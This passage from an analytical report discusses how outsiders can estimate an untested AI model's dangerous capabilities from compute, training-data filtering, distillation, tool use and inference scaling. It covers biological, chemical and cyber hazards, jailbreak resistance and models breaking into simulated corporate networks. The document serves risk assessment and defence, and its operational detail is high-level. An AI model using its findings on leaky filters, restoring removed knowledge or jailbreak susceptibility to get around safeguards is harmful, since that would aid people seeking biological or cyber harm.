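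The gain also varies widely between tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up on three measures after reasoning models appeared, but not on WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code with only five attempts and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on tasks with such limits. Multiplying a model's compute by 10 could therefore underestimate its ability in competition mathematics and overestimate its ability in a skill the developer never trained.

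Outsiders can usually tell from a public model's announcement, or from the way it works through problems, that it has had training in reasoning, but they can rarely tell how much. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months. That pace can't have continued for long, since it would soon have required more compute than developers had, but the growth makes a ratio taken from o1 a poor guide to current models.

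### Tools and prompting

Training compute does not account for the tools people use with a model, which may include a web browser, a programming environment and software that checks the model's work. Davidson, Denain and colleagues proposed a common unit for the benefit of such tools, the compute-equivalent gain, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). It is the factor by which a developer would have to multiply training compute to get the same improvement without the tool.

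To measure a tool's compute-equivalent gain, researchers need a curve of score against compute. In the invented benchmark from the previous section, ten times the compute raised a model's score from 46% to 82%. A tool that produced the same rise would have a compute-equivalent gain of 10 on that benchmark. The same tool might not help at all on another benchmark, just as a calculator doesn't help on a French test.

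Better scaffolding raised GPT-4 Turbo's success on software flaws from 5% to 71% without further training, so the model's compute total stayed the same. Converting that rise into a compute-equivalent gain would require scores from a series of models on the same task, with and without the scaffolding. Eli and Joel, who tried to forecast such gains for the risk-assessment group SaferAI, concluded that the existing data was insufficient. They recommended measuring such gains on benchmarks relevant to dangerous capabilities instead of using an average over many tasks.

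Estimates based on raw compute understate what a well-equipped user can do, and the error tends to grow after release as people build better tools. Eli and Joel point out that this matters especially for open or stolen weights, since the developer can't withdraw the model when someone finds a better way to use it. Outsiders can study commercial products such as Claude Code, which gives the model access to external tools and databases, but not the private tools of a criminal group or an intelligence agency.

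### Distillation

Distillation uses compute in three places: training the teacher model, generating the teacher's outputs, and training the student on those outputs. A student's FLOP total usually includes only the last, so the raw estimate is too low, potentially by a very large factor. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters, and training it took 3% of the teacher's compute.

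The 33-fold gain can't be assumed for distillation in general, because DistilBERT was slightly worse than its teacher and both were small models by current standards. A more relevant estimate concerns Chinese developers who train on the outputs of American models. According to the newsletter ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months. If the lead is proportional to the logarithm of the compute ratio, recovering half of it is equivalent to having √16, or 4, times as much compute. That agrees with Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, which says smaller companies can multiply their compute severalfold through distillation.

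The estimate depends on scarce evidence, such as DeepSeek's experiments with distilling its R1 model. ChinaTalk suggests that the full benefit of following closely behind American companies is probably larger, because followers can also buy older training data cheaply and copy proven techniques. But the benefit may be falling. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its countermeasures, which include hiding its models' full reasoning, have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%. Hiding the reasoning protects programming skill less well, because customers can still see the model's code and tool calls, and can test the code.

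The company that runs the teacher model is sometimes best able to detect distillation. Anthropic could count exchanges with its models, and ChinaTalk reports 151 million in a campaign by Alibaba. Other outsiders depend on disclosures, or on noticing that a model performs much better than expected for its compute.

Distillation inside one company would probably go undetected. Large developers routinely train smaller models on the outputs of their biggest ones, as Meta did with its mid-sized and small Llama 4 models. Some of the Claude models that McCandlish described may have had a larger teacher. If so, the disclosure is weaker evidence that a company could reach the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP in total, including the teacher's training. It would still be just as strong a reason not to judge a released model's capabilities from its own training compute.

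### More computation when answering

A model can often do better if it reasons for longer or makes several attempts. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, measured how far this can replace training. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, while models trained with about a tenth of that compute needed 1.6 million, or about 14 times as many. Ruiloba Portilla gives the increase as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25 times, which does not match those token counts. An earlier analysis by Villalobos and Atkinson put the increase between 10 and 100 times, so either figure is plausible.

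Inference compute can substitute for training compute only within limits. In every period Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores levelled off after a certain number of tokens, and models with more training compute did better at any given number of tokens. This is evidence against Toby Ord's worry that longer reasoning could make a 10^24 FLOP model perform like a 10^27 FLOP one. However, the number of tokens at which scores level off has generally risen over time, so a limit measured on last year's models may be too low for this year's.

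The benefit of extra computation at inference also depends on the task. OpenAI released two open models on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, the larger with about 9 times the training compute. The larger model gained about 5 times as much from each additional token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller one gained more on tau2-bench. Ruiloba Portilla found that the larger model tended to benefit more on harder benchmarks. If the same is true of dangerous tasks, which are often long and difficult, extra computation will help weak models least on those tasks.

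Because of this effect, an estimate based on training compute is too low for users who can afford many more tokens than the testers of the reference model used. More people can afford them each year. Epoch AI found that the cost of reaching a given score falls about 13-fold a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*. Outsiders can measure how a public model's performance changes with the number of tokens it uses, but for a model that its developer keeps private, they can only estimate how many chips the developer could devote to a single problem.

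### Applying several corrections at once

| Correction | Measured size | Visible from outside? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better algorithms and data | About 3 times a year at the frontier until 2025, and 17 to 60 times a year for catching up | Rarely, though the release date is a rough guide |
| Reinforcement learning | About 10 times, including longer reasoning | Its presence usually is, its amount rarely |
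| Tools and prompting | From 5% to 71% on one test of exploiting software flaws | Public tools are, private ones are not |
| Distillation | About 4 times for Chinese developers | Sometimes, mainly to the teacher's owner |
| More computation when answering | 14 to 25 times the tokens replace 10 times the training compute | For public models |

Multiplying these figures would overstate their combined effect. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the gains from each improvement alone multiplied to a factor of 21.7, but the improvements together gave a factor of only 7.9. The corrections here overlap even more clearly. For example, a student model that learns from a reasoning model gets some of the benefit of reinforcement learning through distillation.

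A model two years newer than its reference might need correction factors of 9 for algorithmic efficiency, 10 for reinforcement learning and 4 for distillation, which multiply to 360. If these gains overlapped as much, on a logarithmic scale, as those in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the combined factor would be about 52. Nobody has measured the overlap for these corrections, so the estimated range should include both numbers.

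A reference model similar to the untested model is better because it requires fewer corrections. Corrections matter only where the two models differ, and they can raise or lower the estimate. If both had similar reinforcement learning, the factor of 10 cancels. If only the reference model had it, comparing raw compute overestimates the untested model's capabilities. The same happens if the untested model's developer used compute wastefully, as Grok 3's apparently did. An outsider judging an unreleased Claude model would do much better to start from a recent Claude model than from GPT-4, even though GPT-4's training compute may be easier to estimate.

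### Who reaches new capabilities first

Even if compute poorly predicts what an individual model can do, it may still limit who can build the most capable models. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) argues that greater efficiency has two effects. The access effect lets more developers reach a given level of capability. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 in 2021. The performance effect lets every developer achieve more with the same budget, so the richest move further ahead. Large investors in compute should then be the first to discover new capabilities, including dangerous ones, and smaller developers should follow.

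Pilz and colleagues assume for simplicity that everyone has equal access to better methods and uses only models they trained themselves, but neither is true today. Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors, and companies keep their best methods secret, so a developer with less compute could take the lead for a while. Distillation, theft and open weights give people access to capabilities they could not have trained from scratch.

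The argument holds up better against the McCandlish disclosure if it is about a company's total compute rather than the size of one training run. Anthropic reached the frontier with fairly modest runs, but it has plenty of compute. Its spending on compute was already $433 million in 2023 and, according to Epoch AI, is growing fourfold a year, faster than OpenAI's. Some of that money pays for the experiments that produce better methods. Gundlach and colleagues add that certain improvements look unimpressive at small scale, so a developer without much compute might never notice them.

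An outsider can use a company's total compute to judge whether it could plausibly have a leading general-purpose model, even when the compute of a single training run is a poor guide to that model's capabilities. Specialised models are an exception. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, needed only about 10^20 FLOP, a thousandth of what GPT-3 used. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar biological tools could aid weapons development, and a developer could train one without much money.

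## What the training data reveals about hazardous knowledge

Effective compute can't show whether a developer removed a hazardous subject, such as virology, from the training text. An examiner who learns what the developer removed still has to work out how the removal affects the model's dangerous capabilities.

How much the training data reveals about a dangerous ability depends on where the ability would come from. A model may recall a fact that appeared in its training text. It may assemble a skill from ordinary material, as when a model that has learned to program can also find flaws in programs. Or a user may supply the knowledge later, through a search tool, a document in the prompt or fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples). The composition of the training data is good evidence about what a model can recall, much weaker evidence about the skills it can assemble, and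 almost no evidence about what users can add.

### How often a fact appears

A model is more likely to recall a fact that appears in many of its training documents. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues measured this in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), using trivia questions and models whose training data is public. For each question, they counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of which city Dante was born in. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

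The count is rough. When the team checked 300 matched documents by hand, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

Two checks suggest that rare facts are not simply harder. People given the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. The team also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time after deleting every document relevant to a sample of questions. The second model did much worse on the sampled questions that originally had many relevant documents.

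An outsider can use this result without seeing a company's data. Kandpal and colleagues ranked facts by document count in four large text collections, and the rankings nearly agreed, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. Counts from a public collection are therefore a fair guide to which facts are common in a secret one, unless the developer has filtered the subject or bought unusual data. Counts don't reflect how reliable each source is, though, and *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites experiments in which models absorbed more from sources that had proved reliable than from unreliable ones.

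Larger models recall more rare facts, but BLOOM's accuracy on them rose so slowly with size that, by one estimate, a model would need around a quadrillion parameters to do well. That estimate comes from 2022 models that had to answer from memory. A fact's rarity mattered much less when a search tool found the right document.

### How much a model can store

If a model were too small to hold a body of knowledge, an examiner could rule out recall without seeing the training data. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured storage by training models on biographies of invented people, so that they knew exactly how much information the text contained. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter if each fact came up about 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit if it came up 100 times. (One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question with equally likely answers.) For a model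 with 7 billion parameters, the higher figure gives:

(7 × 10^9) × 2 = 1.4 × 10^10 bits

This is 14 billion bits, or 1.75 gigabytes. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together have about 20.5 billion words and contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge.

A hazardous subject takes up far less space. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used a collection of 24,453 documents on biology related to biological threats, about 150 million tokens in total. Even if every token added a full bit of new knowledge, which is more than Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate implies for Wikipedia and textbooks, the collection would fill about 1% of the model's capacity.

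Real training data is messier than invented biographies. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, a model's capacity for useful facts that appeared 100 times fell by a factor of 20. For the 7-billion-parameter model, that would leave 350 million bits, more than twice what the collection needs, though the model would have to fit everything else it learned into the same space. Capacity fell by only a factor of 2 when Allen-Zhu and Li put a special marker at the start of the useful passages, much as a web address might identify a good source.

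Other estimates of capacity are higher. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter, including a 2025 estimate of 3.6 bits. The capacity of a mixture-of-experts model depends mostly on its total parameter count, not the active count used in the compute formula. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, a model with 32 experts used 8.8% of its parameters for each token but lost only a factor of 1.3 in capacity. At 2 bits per parameter and with the same loss, DeepSeek-V3 could hold about a trillion bits.

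Capacity can therefore rule out broad recall only in tiny models. A model with 10 million parameters could store about 20 million bits, which is too few for the whole collection, but a dangerous task might depend on only a small part of it. Spare capacity is also not evidence that a model has learned a subject.

### Experiments that remove the material

Filtering experiments give the most direct evidence about training data. Researchers train two models the same way but remove the hazardous material from only one model's data.

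O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They had a language model compile a list of technical terms from the 24,453 documents, then flagged training documents that contained at least two of the terms. Their strong filter removed every flagged document, or 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.4% in a short final stage. A weaker filter ran the documents flagged in the final stage through a classifier (a model trained to sort texts into categories) and kept those classified as harmless.

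On a test of knowledge related to biological weapons, the filtered models did no better than chance when they had to rate each possible answer separately. Their general knowledge did not suffer. The results were less clear-cut on multiple-choice questions, but that format can overstate what a model knows. On the original version of the test, always picking the longest answer would score 46%, compared with 25% for guessing.

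Anthropic found a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained a medium-sized model from scratch. The filtered model answered 30.8% of hazardous multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 33.7% for an unfiltered model. Guessing would score 25%, so the margin over guessing fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, which they fairly describe as a 33% reduction. But the unfiltered model scored so little above guessing that the experiment can't show how much knowledge a strong model would lose.

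In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using a token-level filter that hid medical words and phrases but kept the rest of each document. The largest filtered models scored near chance on medical exam questions. Filtering slightly reduced their performance in biology and did not reduce it in more distant subjects.

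Rathi and Radford also expressed the effect as a compute slowdown, which is how many times less compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 7,000 with token filtering and about 30 with document filtering. An estimator can divide a model's training compute by the slowdown before estimating its knowledge of the filtered subject. With document filtering, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would count as one trained with about 3 × 10^23, if the factor of 30 still applied at that scale.

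The 7,000-fold slowdown is less certain. If Rathi and Radford kept the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed, the compute for their models varied by a factor of only about 870, so estimating a 7,000-fold slowdown seems to require extending the unfiltered curve well below their smallest model.

The slowdown grew with model size for both kinds of filtering. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) removed text on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a niche programming language from the training data of models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models also widened with scale on the removed subjects, but stayed small on other subjects.

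If the trend continued, knowing that a developer had filtered its data would be even more informative for large models than for small ones. But Rathi and Radford warn that the trend may reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous ability from the few examples that the filter misses. Among the models in these experiments whose sizes were published, the largest had 6.9 billion parameters, about a hundredth of DeepSeek-V3's total, so the trend is not a reliable guide to leading models.

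These experiments also mostly measured how well models recall or predict text. Roland and colleagues' cybersecurity material came from research papers, while ordinary code stayed in the training data. A model that predicts such papers badly may still be good at finding flaws in code.

### Knowledge that users put back

Filtering reduces what a model can recall, but the model can still use information someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions, each with its answer in the abstract of a scientific paper. Filtered and unfiltered models both did well when the prompt included the abstract. The team points out that a person could use a search tool directly, so the model may add little. This is less reassuring for a stronger model, which could also explain the material and help apply it.

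Fine-tuning can restore missing knowledge more permanently. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models withstood when researchers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. The team acknowledges that this is not very much in absolute terms, and expects good training text to be harder to obtain than computing power. O'Brien later wrote on LessWrong that aggressive filtering may work for a time but won't keep working as models improve.

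Biological sequence models, which learn from DNA or proteins instead of ordinary text, are a clear example of how training data affects hazardous knowledge. Evo 2 learned from about 9 trillion base pairs (letters) of DNA, but its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including humans. According to *The time window before biological AI spreads*, this weakened the model's predictions about human viruses.

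*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar exclusion on protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. As unfiltered models grew, they got better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. Filtered models made only 36% of that improvement (95% interval 13% to 60%), but improved as much as unfiltered ones on other proteins. Removing only some groups of viruses caused a loss mostly limited to those groups.

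Maiwald and colleagues found that training the models on the missing material closed almost all of the performance gap at modest cost, although the cost rose with model size. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che et al., 2025) found that Evo 2 could also regain some of the excluded knowledge quickly, and that the filtered model already contained useful signals. Gains from further training carried over well between closely related viruses but poorly between more distant ones. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that such exclusions slow or deter misuse but don't block it.

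The right estimate therefore depends on who controls the weights. If the weights are public, the examiner should ask what the model could do after someone restored the missing material. If the developer keeps them private and doesn't let customers fine-tune the model, filtering remains useful evidence about what the model can recall. Even then, Maiwald and colleagues caution that no benchmark yet connects biological sequence models' scores to the harm these models could enable.

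### Inference from scattered hints

A model may also learn a fact that no training document states. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested this by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements of the distances and directions between known cities and a place called "City 50337". They added some error to the distances and used only cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. The model could then often identify the place as Paris, and could answer questions about its country and food, without reasoning step by step.

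In other tasks, models worked out how biased a coin was from individual flips, or wrote down a mathematical function after training only on pairs of inputs and outputs. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the researchers gave to both.

This is a strong objection to treating a fact's absence from the data as proof that a model hasn't learned it. But recovering a hazardous procedure would be much harder than identifying City 50337. The model had already learned about Paris and only had to connect a new name to it, and thousands of statements gave evidence for the same short answer. A laboratory procedure has many parts, and some of them may not be recorded in writing, even indirectly. Treutlein and colleagues also found the ability unreliable, particularly when smaller models had to learn complex structures.

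However, GPT-4 is now several generations old. The models behind OpenAI's recent mathematical results found proofs that nobody had written down, which goes well beyond piecing together hints. But mathematics is unusually favourable to this, because a model can reach a proof by reasoning alone, whereas much laboratory knowledge comes from experiments.

Models can also learn from fragments that a document filter would leave in. Rathi and Radford mention that GPT-2 learned basic French from short phrases in English documents.

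A model can also combine harmless training examples into something harmful. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, discuss AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, which US law prevents developers from generating to test their models. In their own experiment, they used harmless substitutes, training image models on pictures of blond people and pictures of people with glasses, but none of blond people with glasses. The models could still generate the combination once they had seen enough examples of each feature. The absence of a combination from the training data therefore doesn't show that a model can't produce it.

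O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents. But Anthropic warns that some abilities with both good and harmful uses may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. Finding exploitable flaws in software is a likely example. Even if a developer deleted every text about hacking from the training data, a model that can repair code would probably still notice many of the code's weaknesses.

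### Secret data, leaky filters and synthetic text

Outsiders rarely know what a developer removed from its training data. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much, by what method or how they checked the result. Stella Biderman, who co-wrote the study, told Fortune (2025) that AI companies are "incredibly secretive", which she attributed to competition and worries about copyright.

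The same article quotes OpenAI's statement that it filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, from the training data of its open-weight model. This is some reason to expect the model to recall such knowledge less well than a similar unfiltered model. But the statement is consistent with both a drop of 3 percentage points, like the one Anthropic measured, and a drop to chance.

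Even a filter that removes nearly all the documents containing a fact may leave enough for a model to learn it. Suppose 10,000 documents contain the fact and a filter removes 99% of them, leaving 100. If BLOOM's accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of the document count, from 25% at 10 documents to 55% at 10,000, the filter would lower it only to 35%. Lowering it to 25% would require removing 99.9% of the documents.

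The filters in the experiments by O'Brien and colleagues and by Rathi and Radford did better than this calculation suggests. One likely reason is that they removed whole subjects, including the background a model would need to understand whatever the filters missed. But real filters also miss some kinds of document more than others. A filter based on a list of English technical terms, for example, will probably miss many texts in other languages.

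When Rathi and Radford added labelling errors to the output of a good classifier, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing more borderline text, but the model then also loses some harmless knowledge.

A filter's test score can also be misleading. Anthropic's best classifier scored 0.96 on a measure that combines how much harmful text a classifier catches with how often it is right when it flags something. Another classifier, which needs less compute, scored 0.94. When the team added the higher-scoring classifier as a second step after the lower-scoring one, filtering slightly raised the model's score on hazardous questions instead of lowering it. The lower-scoring classifier worked better alone. Chen and colleagues suggest that the test was misleading because its documents were machine-written and differed from real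 training text.

Synthetic data can reintroduce hazardous knowledge that a developer filtered out of its web text. If the developer also trains on explanations or answers from an unfiltered model, the new model may learn some of that model's hazardous knowledge, as in distillation. Someone who inspected only the web text would miss this.

O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous documents with incorrect information, then trained filtered models on the results to try to make them more ignorant. Instead, the models' scores on tests of hazardous knowledge often rose. The researchers suspect that the text made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better, so the result doesn't show that the models learned true facts from it. It is still a reason not to assume that synthetic text is harmless because it was meant to be.

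Filtering may also apply to only one version of a model. Roland and colleagues propose storing knowledge of each hazardous subject in separate parts of a network, which the developer can switch off. A company could then offer the public a version without virology and give approved scientists the full version. Anthropic has not used this method in any Claude model. If a developer did use it, an estimate based on the public version would be too low for the full version, which a thief or an insider might obtain.

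### What an examiner should ask for

The most useful thing a developer can provide is a comparison between two models trained the same way, except that one had hazardous material filtered out of its data. The developer should report each model's score on the hazardous subject, along with the score expected from guessing. If a full-sized pair would cost too much, several smaller pairs of different sizes would at least show whether the effect of filtering grows or shrinks with scale.

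The examiner should also ask for:

- the subjects the developer filtered, and the share of documents or tokens it removed at each stage of training, including reinforcement learning
- the filter's miss rate on real documents in several languages, with experts checking a sample of what it let through
- the models that wrote any synthetic data, and whether their own training data was filtered
- test results with a search tool and after fine-tuning on the missing subject
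- any other version of the model that has the missing knowledge, and who can use it.

A developer can answer some questions about its training data without sharing it. The examiner could supply pairs of harmless terms from a hazardous subject, and the developer could count the documents in its final training set that contain both terms in a pair, as Kandpal and colleagues did with Dante and Florence. If those counts were far lower than in a public collection of similar size, while counts for unrelated subjects were normal, the developer's filter probably removed much of the material on the hazardous subject. The examiner should choose the terms, because the developer might choose ones its filter was built to catch.

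If the developer won't say whether the training data included hazardous material, the examiner should assume the model was trained on whatever is publicly available on the subject. A convincing answer that the material was excluded justifies a lower estimate of what the model can recall, but little or no reduction for skills such as finding software flaws, which a model can learn from ordinary code.

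## From general ability to particular dangers

Even with a good estimate of a model's general ability, such as its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, an examiner has to judge whether the model could help someone make a pathogen, break into a network or automate AI research. One approach is to look at how strongly general and hazardous abilities have correlated in past models. Another is to compare the untested model with a single thoroughly tested model, and ask whether any difference between them could have given the untested one a hazardous ability that the other lacks.

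### How closely hazardous knowledge follows general ability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured general ability as the first principal component of 26 chat models' scores on 12 general benchmarks, from grade-school mathematics to medical exams. They then correlated this measure with scores on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. The figures below are rank correlations, where 1 means that two measures put the models in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated.

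| WMDP subject | Correlation with general ability | Correlation with training compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biology | 0.875 | 0.911 |
| Chemistry | 0.811 | 0.830 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.860 | 0.857 |

(The paper prints these with a minus sign, because it counts ignorance of weapons as the safer result.)

These correlations are high. For comparison, Ren and colleagues note that scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 0.815. In 2024, someone could have ranked models by hazardous knowledge about as well from their training compute alone as from a dozen benchmarks. The compute figures cover only 21 of the 26 models, because Ren and colleagues could not estimate compute for the others.

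The correlations are less useful for comparing leading models with each other. The 26 models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B, and it is easy to get a high correlation when the weakest models are barely usable. If the relation is linear with even scatter, the correlation within a narrower group is:

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here r is the correlation across all the models, and u is the narrower group's spread in general ability as a fraction of the full spread. If r is 0.875 and the group is one third as spread out, the correlation within the group, r′, is only 0.52. General ability is therefore a mediocre guide to which of two strong models will do better on questions about viruses, though it separates strong models from weak ones very well.

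*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) compared models of different sizes within one family, which removes most differences in how the models were made. On the biology part of WMDP, Meta's Llama 3 models rose from about 55% with 1 billion parameters to about 85% with 405 billion, a gain of between 11 and 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. The trend has to flatten soon, since another tenfold increase at that rate would take the score to about 97%. The multiple-choice format may exaggerate what the smallest model knew.

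Dombrowski and colleagues also found that removing the models' safeguards hardly changed their scores. Meta's safety training had made the models refuse more often without reducing their knowledge. Refusals are therefore no reason to lower an estimate of a model's knowledge if anyone can download its weights.

### Why the correlation can break

A simple formula shows what the correlation depends on:

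H = bG + S

H is a model's hazardous ability in one subject, G is its general ability, and b is a constant. S represents everything specific to that subject, such as whether the developer filtered the material out or gave the model extra training on it.

Suppose that, among past models, bG has a standard deviation of 1 and S has a standard deviation of 0.55. The correlation between G and H is then 1/√(1 + 0.55²), or 0.88, about what Ren and colleagues found in biology. The correlation is high because past developers made similar choices, so S varied little. If a developer then makes an unusual choice that moves S by 2, its model will be further from the trend than almost any earlier one. An examiner could not have predicted this from the old data, because they contain no such choice.

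Filtering the training data lowers S and leaves G almost unchanged. Intensive reinforcement learning on finding software flaws would raise S but might barely move a general index that includes few security tasks. An examiner who knows of either should start from the correlation and adjust for the difference. One who doesn't know how the developer trained the model should widen the range in both directions.

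Knowledge is also only part of what a malicious user needs. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 commercial models on chemical and biological hazards. Knowledge rose in each of the four model families over 41 months of releases. The researchers also measured how well each model resisted persistent attempts to get round its refusals, and how usable its harmful answers were when those attempts succeeded. The correlations among the three measures were only 0.33 to 0.56, and with 12 models the 95% interval for even the highest runs from about zero to 0.86.

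Ren and colleagues found something similar with three sets of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals. Resistance to them had a correlation of between −0.28 and −0.43 with general ability, so more capable models were, if anything, slightly easier to jailbreak. A general score therefore supports an estimate of a model's knowledge, but estimating what customers can get out of the model requires separate evidence about its safeguards.

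### Biology

General ability is most predictive of performance on written tests, and leading models have done well on these for some time. CSIS cites a 2025 report in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that leading models exceeded expert baselines on various biology and chemistry tests and outperformed experts at troubleshooting certain kinds of laboratory problems.

In the study of virus-recovery protocols described earlier, nonexperts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those with only the internet. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 4.7 times the odds is less than 4.7 times the chance. If 5% of people with only the internet would succeed, about 20% would succeed with a model. If 50% would succeed with only the internet, about 82% would with a model. Either would be a substantial effect, but the study measured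 help with writing a protocol, not with carrying it out.

The laboratory trial found no significant effect on completing the work itself, which is good evidence against a very large effect of mid-2025 models on novices but doesn't rule out a moderate one. If its 153 participants were split evenly and 5% of the unaided group finished, a model that doubled the rate to 10% would produce a significant result only about one time in five.

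If a general score implies that an untested model would do well on virology exams, the model could probably explain and plan laboratory work. Whether it could help a particular person complete that work depends on what that person already has. CSIS argues that AI may add most for a well-resourced laboratory or a technically capable insider, who already have the materials and technique that a novice lacks. An estimate should therefore specify the kind of user, not just say that "the model is dangerous in biology".

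### Biological models that need little compute

This reasoning doesn't apply to biological sequence models. They don't answer exam questions, so they can't be scored on a general index, and their pretraining loss measures how well they predict genetic letters or amino acids instead of words. They can also be very good at a narrow task with little compute. AlphaFold was trained with roughly 10^20 FLOP, an amount at which any curve fitted to language models would predict almost no useful ability.

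The US government considered training data as well as compute when it set reporting rules in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. Developers had to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations.

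The lower line would have caught the largest biological models. Evo 2's biggest version has 40 billion parameters, and it learned from about 9 trillion letters of DNA. Counting each letter as a token, the usual formula gives:

6 × (40 × 10^9) × (9 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

Evo 2's training compute is about 22 times the biological threshold of 10^23 operations, but only about a forty-sixth of the general threshold. AlphaFold's is a thousandth of even the biological threshold. That threshold also doesn't depend on which biological sequences a model is trained on. A much smaller model trained mainly on the human viruses left out of Evo 2's training data could be more hazardous and still fall below the threshold.

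An estimate for a sequence model should therefore depend mainly on the organisms in its training data and the task it performs, and much less on compute. It also has to account for the people using the model. CSIS describes work from August 2026 in which researchers used genome models to generate thousands of candidate genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that kill bacteria. They synthesised nearly 300 and recovered 16 viable viruses, or about 5%. The project needed expert researchers, specially fine-tuned models, computational filtering and extensive laboratory screening.

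That need for expertise may shrink, because a general model that can write and run programs could operate a specialised model for someone who doesn't know how. Two models may therefore be unacceptable together even if each looks acceptable on its own. I know of no compute total that measures this combined risk, and adding the two models' FLOP certainly doesn't.

### Cybersecurity

Cyber ability has been measured directly over time, so an examiner can extend that trend instead of inferring the hazard from general ability. AISI tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, known as their time horizon. It estimated in November 2025 that this horizon was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than even the faster trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability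 is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).

A doubling time of 8 months means 2.8-fold growth a year, and one of 4.7 months means 5.9-fold growth. Three months of new models therefore doubled the growth an examiner would have forecast for the following year. The newer figure is close to the 4.2 months METR found for software engineering over a similar period. This suggests that cyber ability has largely kept pace with programming skill, so an untested model's coding scores are probably a better basis for estimating its cyber ability than its general index score.

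The horizon measure has now reached its limit. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports AISI's own caveats. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and the tests cover only some of the skills that a real attack requires. AISI also caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, and without that cap the models succeed so often that no horizon can be calculated. Task length is also an inexact predictor of whether a model will succeed, since models fail at some tasks that people do quickly.

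AISI has therefore moved towards cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to break into. The first one that a model completed was "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a corporate network. Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. If every step were equally hard and independent, the models' success rates per step would be 98.4% and 96.3%. A difference this small might barely show up on a general benchmark, but it can double the chance of completing a long attack.

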